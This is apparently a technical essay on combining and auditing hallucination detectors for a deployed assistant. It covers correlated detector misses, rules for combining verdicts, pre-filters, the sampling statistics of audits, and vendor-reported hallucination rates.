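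The dataset includes many sentences that people interpret differently, which may explain some of these errors but doesn't seem to be the main explanation. On 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On another task, where the judges chose the better of two answers, the majority vote was right 93% of the time but the panel had 1.99 effective votes. Having the judges reason step by step before answering raised the correlation on the original task to 0.456.

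Pairing judges from different developers helped little here too. The average correlation between judges from the same developer was only 0.047 higher than between judges from different developers. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Effective votes are less useful to an operator with two detectors because they don't depend on the detectors' miss rates. At a correlation of 0.36, the formula always gives 1.47 votes, but the number of false answers that pass both detectors would be 63 a day with miss rates of 20% and 30%, and 14 a day with miss rates of 5% and 10%.

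If an operator adds a third detector, miss rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine how many errors all three miss. Suppose each detector misses half of the false answers, and the misses are uncorrelated in every pair. If each false answer gets past either exactly one detector or all three, a quarter of the false answers could get past all three. If each gets past either exactly two detectors or none, no false answer would get past all three.

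*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a gap of this kind. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small count, and the models were answering questions, not checking answers. But pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more detectors all miss the same error, so those joint misses have to be counted directly.

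### How far these results carry over

Gorbett and Kohli each compare language models that receive the same text and judge it in much the same way. The operator's uncertainty detector and evidence checker use different information, and Tong and colleagues argue that checking documents can reveal a false answer that the model repeats every time. It is therefore reasonable to expect a correlation below 0.36.

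The closest evidence comes from UniFact (Su and colleagues). Its averages imply a correlation of roughly 0.05 between the two kinds of detector, compared with 0.27 between two internal-signal detectors. If the 0.05 correlation held in the running example, 35 false answers would pass both detectors each day. However, UniFact's figures combine misses with false alarms, so the correlation for misses alone could be quite different.

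Two detectors can differ in design and still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which write no text. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the two designs to fail in different places. Much of the work was grading essays and conversations on a scale, and both kinds of judge tended to give lower marks than people did. Some of the shared error may therefore come from shared strictness, which has no obvious counterpart in checking a return period. Still, both designs had only the submitted text and what they had learned in training, so there was little reason to expect one to have information the other lacked.

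A judge can also share errors with the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from each developer to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have chosen it too. They overrated models from their own developer the most. If the operator's evidence checker uses an LLM judge that falls back on its own memory when the search finds nothing, the checker may well pass the same misconceptions as the uncertainty detector.

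Some evidence suggests that models differ in which errors they make consistently. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of them. A probe that used a second model to read the answers also caught more of these repeated errors than one that used only the model that wrote them. But the 9.6% isn't a miss rate, because a model that wouldn't give a wrong answer unprompted may still accept it when another model presents it.

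Documents can also be a shared cause of errors. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that systems built on different models often share a source of evidence, and it treats failures as partly shared and partly independent. The same approach works for the invented assistant, which copies 60 of its 500 false answers from an outdated help page. If it copies the same wrong answer in every sample, the uncertainty detector will miss all 60. The evidence checker will miss them too if it uses the same page.

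To reach the miss rates in the example, the uncertainty detector must miss 40 of the other 440 false answers and the evidence checker 90. If those misses are unrelated, about 8 answers will pass both:

$$440 \times \frac{40}{440} \times \frac{90}{440} \approx 8$$

Adding the 60 gives 68 joint misses and a correlation of 0.42. One bad page could therefore give detectors that work in completely different ways a higher correlation than the probes in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. If the operator gave the evidence checker the current terms of sale and it then caught all 60, only the 8 would remain, which is a bigger improvement than any plausible change of model would bring.

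To find out how often this happens, the operator would need false answers that the assistant actually gave, because planted errors may be easier to detect or have different causes. The people who label the answers also need better sources than the detectors have, or they too will accept the outdated return period. The operator would then run both detectors at the live system's thresholds and count each detector's total misses and the joint misses. Recording the cause of each joint miss would show whether a better document could have prevented it.

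Su and colleagues could make the same count from the verdicts they already have. It would give a better estimate than a correlation taken from elsewhere, although it would cover only two older models and questions from public collections. An operator's own count has to include answers that neither detector flagged. Many companies have people review only flagged answers, so the reviewers never see the errors that both detectors missed.

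## Combining detectors and acting when they disagree

The 63 false answers a day that both detectors miss will reach customers no matter how the operator combines the detectors' results. The operator still has to decide whether to release answers flagged by only one detector. Releasing them lets through more false answers, while withholding them blocks more sound ones.

### Three rules for two verdicts

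The earlier counts covered only false answers. Suppose the uncertainty detector also flags 10% of the 9,500 sound answers, the evidence checker flags 5%, and these false alarms are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a sound answer is

$$1-(1-0.10)(1-0.05)=0.145,$$

which comes to 1,378 answers a day. Both flag only 0.5%, or 48.

The operator could withhold an answer if either detector flags it, or only if both do. A third option is to withhold it if both flag it and send it to an employee if only one does. The table compares these rules with using each detector alone, assuming the employee never makes a mistake.

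| Rule | False answers stopped | False answers that pass | Sound answers withheld | Answers to review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncertainty detector alone | 400 | 100 | 950 | 0 |
| Evidence checker alone | 350 | 150 | 475 | 0 |
| Withhold if either flags | 437 | 63 | 1,378 | 0 |
| Withhold if both flag | 313 | 187 | 48 | 0 |
| Review disagreements | 437 | 63 | 48 | 1,454 |

Withholding an answer when either detector flags it stops 37 more false answers than using the uncertainty detector alone, but also blocks 428 more sound ones. The operator might stop the same 37 by setting the uncertainty detector to flag more answers, so that is worth testing before paying for a second detector.

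Withholding an answer only when both detectors flag it lets through more false answers than using either detector alone. But 87% of the answers withheld this way are false, compared with 24% when a flag from either detector is enough. *MAM-AI* (2026) uses this kind of rule to measure the error rate of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Only 36% to 57% of the answers flagged by its first detector, Lynx, were real hallucinations, so GPT-5 checks every flagged answer and discards those that are only incomplete or are refusals. Errors that Lynx misses never reach GPT-5. The paper states that the audit "shares no blind spot" with the assistant because the models come from different families. That claim is too strong, since Kohli's judges shared many errors across developers.

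Reviewing disagreements seems to combine the advantages of the other two rules, but it takes a lot of work. The employee would have to read 124 false answers and 1,330 sound ones a day. At three minutes each, that is 73 hours, or about nine full-time jobs. Only one in twelve of these answers would be false, and people who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully. If the reviewers caught 80% of the 124 false answers, another 25 would reach customers.

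*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives similar advice for a different task, choosing which studies to include in a literature review. It suggests accepting the extra work a liberal rule creates when misses are especially serious, and reviewing only uncertain or disputed cases when staff are scarce. *HALT* (2026), which presents a hallucination detector, recommends that people also review unflagged answers in safety-critical uses. Reviewing only disagreements can't reveal errors that both detectors missed.

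### When false alarms coincide

Two detectors may well raise false alarms on the same answers. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, had the decision model Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra check the same 495 claims against documents. People had labelled 198 of the claims unsupported and 297 supported. The published counts are enough to work out how each rule would have done:

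| Rule | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Flagged if false alarms were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jev alone | 152 | 54 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 170 | 79 | – |
| Flag if either flags | 174 | 91 | 119 |
| Flag if both flag | 148 | 42 | 14 |

Both models flagged the same 42 supported claims, three times as many as expected if their false alarms were independent. Because of this overlap, the "either" rule raised fewer false alarms than expected, and the "both" rule was much less precise than expected. Adding Jev to GPT-6 Astra caught only four more unsupported claims and raised 12 more false alarms.

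These two evidence checkers read the same documents, so an uncertainty detector and an evidence checker may share fewer false alarms. But if the false alarms in the running example had a correlation of 0.36, like the misses, both detectors would flag 271 sound answers instead of 48. At least one detector would flag 1,154 sound answers instead of 1,378, and the reviewers would have 1,007 answers to read instead of 1,454. The operator therefore needs to count joint false alarms as well as joint misses.

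### UniFact's two combinations

The rules above use only each detector's verdict. Su and colleagues tested two ways of using more information in UniFact. The first averages the scores:

1. Run an internal-signal detector and a fact verifier on the answer.
2. Put both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that the answer is more likely to be false.
3. Take the average, giving each score equal weight.

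They tried this with four pairs of detectors. The second combination, which they call a pipeline, gives priority to evidence:

1. Search Wikipedia with the question and the answer.
2. Have a language model decide whether the passages support the answer, contradict it or don't contain enough information.
3. If they support or contradict it, accept that verdict.
4. If there isn't enough information, use an internal-signal score, such as length-normalised entropy.

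Su and colleagues write that simple combinations "consistently and significantly outperform all individual approaches". The table gives AUCs for the best of the 17 single detectors, the best of the four averages, and the pipeline.

| Model and question set | Best single detector | Best average | Pipeline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, 2WikiMultihopQA, linked facts | 0.699 | **0.727** | 0.703 |
| Llama, 2WikiMultihopQA, comparisons | 0.781 | 0.813 | **0.818** |
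| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.754 | 0.790 | **0.799** |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.763 | **0.822** | 0.788 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.826 | **0.855** | 0.809 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.790 | **0.825** |
| Qwen, 2WikiMultihopQA, linked facts | 0.721 | **0.724** | 0.496 |
| Qwen, 2WikiMultihopQA, comparisons | **0.745** | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.769 | **0.823** | 0.749 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.747 | **0.803** | 0.757 |
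| Qwen, PopQA | **0.813** | 0.807 | 0.810 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.812 | **0.860** | 0.818 |

Combining detectors improves results on average, but not consistently. A combination does best in ten of the twelve rows, and each of the five combinations leads at least once. The pipeline beats the best single detector in seven rows. The averages beat the better of their two components in only 26 of 48 comparisons, so adding a second score made the result worse nearly as often as it improved it.

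It is fairer to use the same method for all twelve rows. The pipeline then averages 0.76, the four score averages range from 0.69 to 0.74, and the best single detector of either kind averages 0.69. This is better evidence for combining detectors than the number of wins, although an operator would still need to test the chosen combination on answers from its own system.

The pipeline scored 0.4958 on Qwen's linked-fact questions, which is no better than guessing. Falling back from one detector to the other couldn't help, because the verifier that searched with the question and answer scored 0.51 on those questions and length-normalised entropy scored 0.50. Only MIND, a classifier that reads activations, did well on them, and averaging its score with a verifier's gave the 0.724.

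On PopQA, by contrast, the pipeline scored 0.81 for Llama, well above the same verifier (0.49) and length-normalised entropy (0.59). This may be because the verifier's published instructions call for only a single number, whereas the pipeline needs a verifier that can also report that it lacks information. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, for which searches often fail, so letting the verifier abstain may have helped more than adding the uncertainty score.

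The pipeline also has a weakness that its AUC doesn't show. Once the verifier reaches a definite verdict, the uncertainty score has no effect. If the invented assistant's outdated help page supports a 30-day return period, the pipeline accepts the answer regardless of its uncertainty score.

### What a disagreement can reveal

Averaging the detectors' scores discards information about why they disagree. If the model is confident in an answer that a document refutes, the uncertainty score might be 0.1 and the evidence score 0.9. If the model is unsure of an answer that a document supports, the scores might be 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs average 0.5, but the operator should probably withhold the first answer and release the second.

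The table lists combinations of results, their likely causes and what the operator could do. In the last two rows, the evidence checker compares the answer with both the help page and a more authoritative source, such as the current terms of sale.

| Results | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Model confident, evidence refutes the answer | The model has settled on a false answer, or the evidence is old or off the subject | Withhold the answer, check the evidence, and write a new answer from it if it is sound |
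| Model uncertain, evidence supports the answer | The model lacks a fact that the document contains, or could word a correct answer in many ways | Release the answer with its source if the source supports every claim |
| Model confident, no evidence found | The search failed, or the model is repeating a false answer | Search again using the answer, then send it to a person if the search still finds nothing |
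| Model uncertain, no evidence found | The model is probably guessing | Tell the customer that the assistant doesn't know |
| Help page supports the answer, terms of sale refute it | The help page is wrong | Withhold the answer and correct the page |
| Help page doesn't mention the answer, terms of sale support it | The help page is incomplete | Release the answer unless the operator promised to use only the help pages, and add the fact |

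These are starting points for an investigation, because one pattern can have several causes. In the first row, the cause may be a misleading phrase in the prompt, as in the Eric Clapton example, rather than wrong knowledge. If the model answers correctly without that phrase, a clearer prompt may help more than another document.

However, heavy reliance on one phrase isn't a sign of error. When Tong and colleagues neutralised single phrases in questions about scientists, the model's preference between the two candidates shifted by about as much for correct answers (0.50 on their scale) as for wrong ones (0.45).

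Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a detector called FRANQ that takes account of some of these differences. It first estimates whether the retrieved passages support a claim, then uses a different uncertainty score for each possibility:

$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

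For longer answers, the score for unfaithful claims is the probability that the model gives the same words when it can't see the passages. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a customer that a laptop has a headphone socket, but the help page doesn't mention one. With invented probabilities of 0.1 for faithful, 0.5 for true if faithful and 0.9 for true if unfaithful, the result is

$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.9=0.86.$$

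A faithfulness detector would flag this answer, but FRANQ would probably pass it. FRANQ might also pass the outdated return period. If the claim is faithful with probability 0.95, and its probability of being true is 0.9 if faithful and 0.3 if not, its overall probability of being true is 0.87.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested bad sources by having GPT-4o put plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. They measured how well each detector chose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random. The faithfulness score alone got −0.03, FRANQ got 0.48 and semantic entropy got 0.45. But for this test they had changed FRANQ to use the model's memory for faithful claims as well, after finding that this worked best on corrupted passages. An operator wouldn't know to make that change without already suspecting the source. The model may also have learned the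 test's correct facts in training, which it couldn't have done for a return period that the company changed last week.

On ordinary short questions, FRANQ's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.002 to 0.03 higher than that of the best single uncertainty score, depending on the model. But it needed few labelled examples, with results levelling off at about 120 short answers or 300 claims from longer answers.

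### Disagreements over definitions

Detectors sometimes disagree because they check for different things. Even perfect faithfulness and factuality detectors would disagree about the invented assistant's 60 false answers from an outdated page and its 300 true answers that no help page supports. If each detector scores flagged answers 1 and all others 0, each of these 360 answers gets an average score of 0.5, so no threshold on that average can separate the false answers from the true ones.

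The operator has to decide which property matters for release. The invented assistant's definition of error prioritizes truth, so its operator would want to withhold only the 60. A company that requires both properties would withhold all 360.

Human reviewers need the same decision in advance. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined up to 100 examples on which the dataset's label and two language models didn't all agree. Neither had experience in hallucination research, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. They could see the original label and both models' explanations, which may have influenced them. Two other people using different definitions could reasonably have labeled the examples differently.

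### Filters that decide what to check

A false answer can also get through because no detector examined it. HaluGate is a system designed to save time by skipping some prompts. vLLM, a project that develops software for running language models, gives the example of an assistant that looks up the Eiffel Tower. The tool correctly returns 1887–1889 and 330 metres, but the model tells the user that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate works in three stages:

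1. A filter called Sentinel reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking.
2. If it will, and a tool or the user has supplied relevant information, a detector marks the words in the answer that this information doesn't support.
3. Another model decides whether each marked passage contradicts the information, goes beyond it or is in fact supported. It discards the flags on supported passages.

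The operator can have HaluGate block a flagged answer, add a visible warning, put a warning in the response headers, or only record the result. Customers won't see a header warning unless the operator's software displays it. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *hallucination detection* page, the feature is off until the operator enables it.

By vLLM's account, the second-stage detector misses nearly half of hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are wrong. The third stage can remove wrong flags but can't recover missed hallucinations. HaluGate also checks only whether an answer is faithful to the tool output, so it can't catch errors in that output. If the model states a wrong birth year for Einstein without calling a tool, the system can only warn that it had nothing to check the answer against.

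The filter adds another kind of miss. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) reports that 40% to 60% of prompts skip the later stages, and gives the expected cost per prompt as

$$C_{\text{filter}} + p\,(C_{\text{detector}} + k\,C_{\text{explainer}}),$$

where $p$ is the share of prompts that go on to checking and $k$ is the average number of flagged passages. If $p$ is 0.5, the cost of the later stages falls by half. The formula doesn't include the cost of errors in the answers that skip them.

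Sentinel classified 96.4% of its validation prompts correctly. But llm-semantic-router's *HaluGate Sentinel* describes data that contrasts questions from factual benchmarks with tasks such as creative writing, coding and mathematics, and real requests often mix the two. "Write a friendly email explaining our return policy" is a writing task, but the email may state the wrong number of days. The sample code sends a prompt for checking only if Sentinel's confidence that it needs checking is at least 60%, so a prompt rated at 55% would skip the check. The documentation warns about skipping too much and recommends cautious thresholds in fields such as medicine and finance. Sentinel's training data was only in English.

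If a share $s$ of false answers comes from skipped prompts and the detectors jointly miss a share $m$ of the rest, the total share that passes is

$$s + (1-s)\,m.$$

Suppose a filter skips the prompts behind a fifth of the invented assistant's false answers, so the detectors never check those answers. If the system withholds any answer that either detector flags, and the joint miss rate is 12.6%, about 150 false answers would pass each day instead of 63, including 100 that were never checked.

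Other systems use confidence to decide what needs a further check. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) proposes a fact-checker that skips the search when its model is confident about a claim. In the running example, suppose the evidence checker examined only the answers that the uncertainty detector had flagged, and made the final decision on them. The confident mistakes that most need outside evidence would never reach the evidence checker. The system would withhold an answer only if both detectors flagged it, so 187 false answers would pass.

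A weak first filter makes this worse. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) suggests using a very fast check of an answer's words to select uncertain or high-risk answers for slower detectors. The check has an AUC of about 0.58. If the scores for false and sound answers followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with that AUC that sent 30% of sound answers to the slower detectors would send only about 41% of false ones. The other 59% of false answers would bypass the slower detectors.

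Do Rosario and Atef tested a similar arrangement, in which Jev judged every claim and passed those with low confidence to GPT-6 Astra. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra alone, and had about the same balanced accuracy. But it accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Passing on a similar share of claims chosen at random cost $2.81 and did about as well on balanced accuracy. Jev's confidence was better at separating supported from unsupported claims (AUC 0.87) than at separating Jev's correct verdicts from its mistakes (AUC 0.72). Only the second helps to choose which claims to pass on.

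Errors that the first checker accepts are also hard to notice afterwards. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had small models solve maths problems and GPT-4o-mini judge the solutions without seeing the correct answers. A stronger model replaced the solutions that GPT-4o-mini rejected. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model but 55% of those from a much larger one, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 and another strong judge accepted only 5% to 9% of wrong answers, but GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong.

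In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on the corrections to its rejected answers. The retraining made the model worse. The true error rate of the answers users would receive ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate estimated from GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and an operator who saw only the estimate would have had no reason to investigate.

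## Auditing a deployed system and stating what has been shown

To find errors that both detectors miss, people have to check answers that both detectors passed. Suppose the operator of the invented assistant withholds any answer that either detector flags. On an average day the system withholds 1,815 answers and sends 8,185 to customers, of which 63 (about 0.8%) are false. The operator doesn't know that rate and needs an audit to estimate it.

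### Drawing the answers

An audit could go like this:

1. Save every answer from a set period, such as four weeks, with the documents the assistant retrieved, any log of its actions and both detectors' verdicts.
2. Draw 3,000 answers at random from those that reached customers, and 400 from those that the system withheld.
3. Mix the two groups and have two qualified people label each answer under the written definition. Hide the verdicts, because someone who knows that both detectors passed an answer may read it less carefully.
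4. Record the cause of each error and which detectors flagged it.

At three minutes an answer, this takes 340 hours of reading, less than five days' worth of the disagreement reviews described earlier.

Checking only flagged answers would take less work, but it can't reveal errors that both detectors missed. Reviewers who read all 1,815 flagged answers would find the same 437 false ones whether another 63 false answers had reached customers or another 600. Customer complaints are also incomplete, because people complain only about errors they notice.

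There is a statistical method that seems to get around this. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Treating the detectors as the two catches, the estimated number of errors that both miss is

$$\frac{\text{caught only by the first}\times\text{caught only by the second}}{\text{caught by both}}.$$

If the detectors' errors are unrelated, this gives 120 × 70 / 280 = 30, which is correct. At a correlation of 0.36, it gives 87 × 37 / 313, or about 10, but the true number is 63. In the worst case, where 100 false answers pass, it gives zero. The method fails because shared misses make the detectors agree more often on the errors they catch, and the formula's estimate of the remaining errors falls as that agreement rises.

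Auditors who want examples to fix do well to concentrate on answers that only just passed, where Gorbett and colleagues found more errors. They can estimate an error rate from this sample only if they know how likely each answer was to be picked and weight the results accordingly.

### How many answers to check

If a share $p$ of the answers sent to customers is false, the chance that $n$ random ones are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

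$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 answers contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. Supporting a claim that fewer than 0.1% of answers are false takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. The table gives the bounds for a few other results.

| Errors found | 300 answers checked | 1,000 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
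| 1 | 1.6% | 0.47% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.77% | 0.26% |

Finding no false answers in a sample of 300 doesn't show that a system sends none. About 0.8% of the answers the invented assistant sends are false, and roughly one in ten audits of that size would find none of them. An operator who ran several small audits and published the best could easily report zero errors.

An audit of 3,000 answers would find about 23 errors. The operator could then say with 95% confidence that between 0.5% and 1.2% of the answers sent in that period were false, or roughly 40 to 94 a day. Even an audit this large leaves a good deal of uncertainty, and its result applies only to the four weeks from which the answers came.

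### When the labels are wrong

The sampling bounds assume that the labels are right. Suppose the labellers recognise a share $s$ of false answers and wrongly call a share $f$ of sound ones false. The share they label false is then

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

If $p$ is 0.77%, $s$ is 90% and $f$ is only 1%, they will label about 51 of the 3,000 answers false, and 30 of those 51 will be sound. Solving the equation for $p$ corrects for this, but only if the operator knows $f$ precisely. If $f$ could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the same 51 labels are consistent with a true error rate from 0.2% to 1.3%, and a larger sample of answers would not narrow that range.

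Published benchmarks contain errors too. *SimpleQA*, a summary of how OpenAI built the benchmark of that name, estimates the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the benchmark's. With a 3% error rate, a model that scored 99% would have to match some of the benchmark's errors.

Answers wrongly marked "false" are fairly easy to correct, because there are few enough that a third person can check each one with the department responsible. Answers wrongly marked "sound" are harder to catch, since nobody will look at them again. The operator can measure how often labellers miss errors by adding known errors to the sample and counting how many they catch. If they catch 80%, a clean sample of 3,000 supports a bound of about 0.125%, not 0.1%. The planted errors need to be as subtle as real ones, or the measured catch rate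 will be too high.

Some answers will stay unresolved because even specialists often disagree about borderline cases. If the labellers find 23 errors and can't settle another 12 answers, the estimated error rate is 0.8% with those 12 counted as sound and 1.2% with them counted as errors. Leaving them out would hide the cases where the definition is weakest.

### Misses by type of error

An overall miss rate can hide a type of error that the detectors hardly ever catch. To estimate miss rates by type, the operator has to scale up the two samples separately. Each of the 3,000 passed answers stands for about 2.7 that customers received in a day, and each of the 400 withheld answers stands for about 4.5. Suppose the audit finds the following:

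| Cause of error | Found in passed sample | Found in withheld sample | Missed per day | Caught per day | Joint miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outdated help page | 19 | 2 | 52 | 9 | 85% |
| Anything else | 4 | 94 | 11 | 427 | 2.5% |
| All errors | 23 | 96 | 63 | 436 | 13% |

The 13% total matches neither row. An operator who saw only the total might look for a better detector, even though correcting the help page would remove most of the errors that get through. Small counts also leave miss rates uncertain. If the audit had found 30 invented discounts and the detectors had caught them all, the operator could conclude only that the miss rate for invented discounts is below about 10%.

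A real case comes from Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*. They had a small Mistral model, and versions of it fine-tuned on financial text, summarise 240 passages, 80 of them from companies' annual filings. One passage reported that data-centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no sums of money. A fine-tuned model summarised it as revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%. Li and Liu's detector uses text-matching rules to look for three kinds of invented quantity:

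- an amount with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion"
- an amount without one, such as "3.3 billion"
- a claim that implies a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels"

Two people independently labelled a sample of the summaries. The table shows how many of the errors they agreed on were missed by the detector. It also gives Cohen's kappa, which measures their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

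| Kind of error | Confirmed errors | Missed | Miss rate | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amount with a currency | 88 | 1 | 1.1% | 0.88 |
| Amount without a currency | 73 | 34 | 46.6% | 0.66 |
| Implied quantity | 35 | 16 | 45.7% | 0.45 |
| All | 196 | 51 | 26.0% | – |

The average miss rate depends on the mix of errors. If nine in ten errors had been amounts with a currency, the same detector would have missed only about 6% of all errors, while still missing nearly half of the subtler ones.

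The higher miss rates are less certain than they look because Li and Liu left out the summaries on which the two people disagreed, which were 40 of 150 for implied quantities. If all 40 contained errors, the miss rate for that kind could be anywhere from 21% to 75%, depending on how many the detector had flagged. The second row may overstate the practical problem. Nearly all the misses in that row came from passages without amounts, where the fine-tuned models usually invented a dollar amount. People sometimes counted the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" as a separate error, so the rule for currencies may already have flagged many of those summaries.

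The third row is easier to explain. The rule accepts a claim about a trend if the claim's key word appears anywhere in the source. A made-up statement that debt was stable would therefore pass if the source described stable profit margins.

### When to repeat the audit

Changing the model can alter both the number of errors and how easy they are to catch. Li and Liu's detector flagged an invented currency amount in about 6% of the original model's summaries, and most of those flags were false alarms. After the model was fine-tuned on financial text, the detector flagged 82.5% of its summaries. Detection can also get harder as models improve. Rajput and colleagues found that their judge accepted far more of the larger model's wrong answers.

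A new topic or kind of document can have as large an effect. Li and Liu's detector flagged none of the original model's summaries for currency amounts on synthetic passages that contained figures, but it flagged 35% on real filings with figures. Li and Liu checked the flagged summaries and found that the model had copied the amounts correctly, in a format that triggered the rule. An operator who had tested only on synthetic text would not have expected these false alarms. Probes have also often done badly on data unlike their training examples.

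A new threshold changes which answers pass, but the operator may be able to reuse the old labels. If the new threshold is stricter, every answer that passes now would also have passed before, so the operator can drop the newly flagged answers from the sample and recalculate. If it is more lenient, some answers that used to be withheld will reach customers. The audit sampled those answers less heavily, so the estimate will be less precise, and the operator will probably need to label more answers.

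The audit can also go out of date without any change to the software. If the company shortens its return period, an answer that states the old period becomes false, even though the labellers called it sound. It seems sensible to audit a small sample continuously, for example 100 answers a day (about 3,000 a month), and to do a full audit before any change of model.

### How AI developers measure factual errors

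A model developer's figures measure quite different things from an audit of the deployed system, so companies that build on the model may not be able to use those figures to skip part of the audit.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It gives the share of responses that contain any error and the share that repeat the reported one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. OpenAI warns that it chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. The card doesn't identify the grader or report how often the grader agrees with people. OpenAI's card for an October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on user-flagged cases.

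Real conversations are a good source of test questions, but these came from errors that users had noticed, so a wrong return period that nobody questioned would never enter the test. The comparison may also favour the newer model. If GPT-5.6 Sol made the errors in some of these conversations, we should expect it to do worse on them than on a fresh set of equally hard questions.

OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. Each score is the model's best across levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI notes that the test conditions may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that Astra's figure changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations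 vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. That is reasonable, but if scores vary that much, a rate of 2% or 4% is hard to interpret.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about this benchmark and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the sampling error. The 95% range for an error rate of 4.2% is about 3% to 6% if there were 21 errors in 500 responses, but 3.7% to 4.8% if there were 210 in 5,000.

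OpenAI has used other measures over the past year or so:

- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, used SimpleQA. The newer of two versions of GPT-5 answered 44% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 52%.
- For GPT-5.2, according to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%*, a model with web access graded responses to thousands of prompts that resembled ChatGPT conversations. It found incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, but a major error in 5.8% of responses. If the first figure is a share of individual claims, the two are compatible, because a response with seven claims has seven chances to be wrong.
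- In August 2026, according to DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI counted responses to financial, medical and legal prompts that had at least one factual error. They were about 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. A reduction of that size could be from 10% to 3.2%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

Anthropic relies more on question sets that outsiders can look up. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises its tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. The model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. On ECLeKTic, a Google dataset with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, it was wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it tried to answer and on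 18% of those it didn't get right, the measure Artificial Analysis uses. Any of these three figures (12.1%, 27% or 18%) could be advertised as the hallucination rate.

Combined scores cause similar confusion. The AA-Omniscience Index rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones more than refusals. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index and on accuracy, but 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. That weakness would matter most to the operator of the invented assistant.

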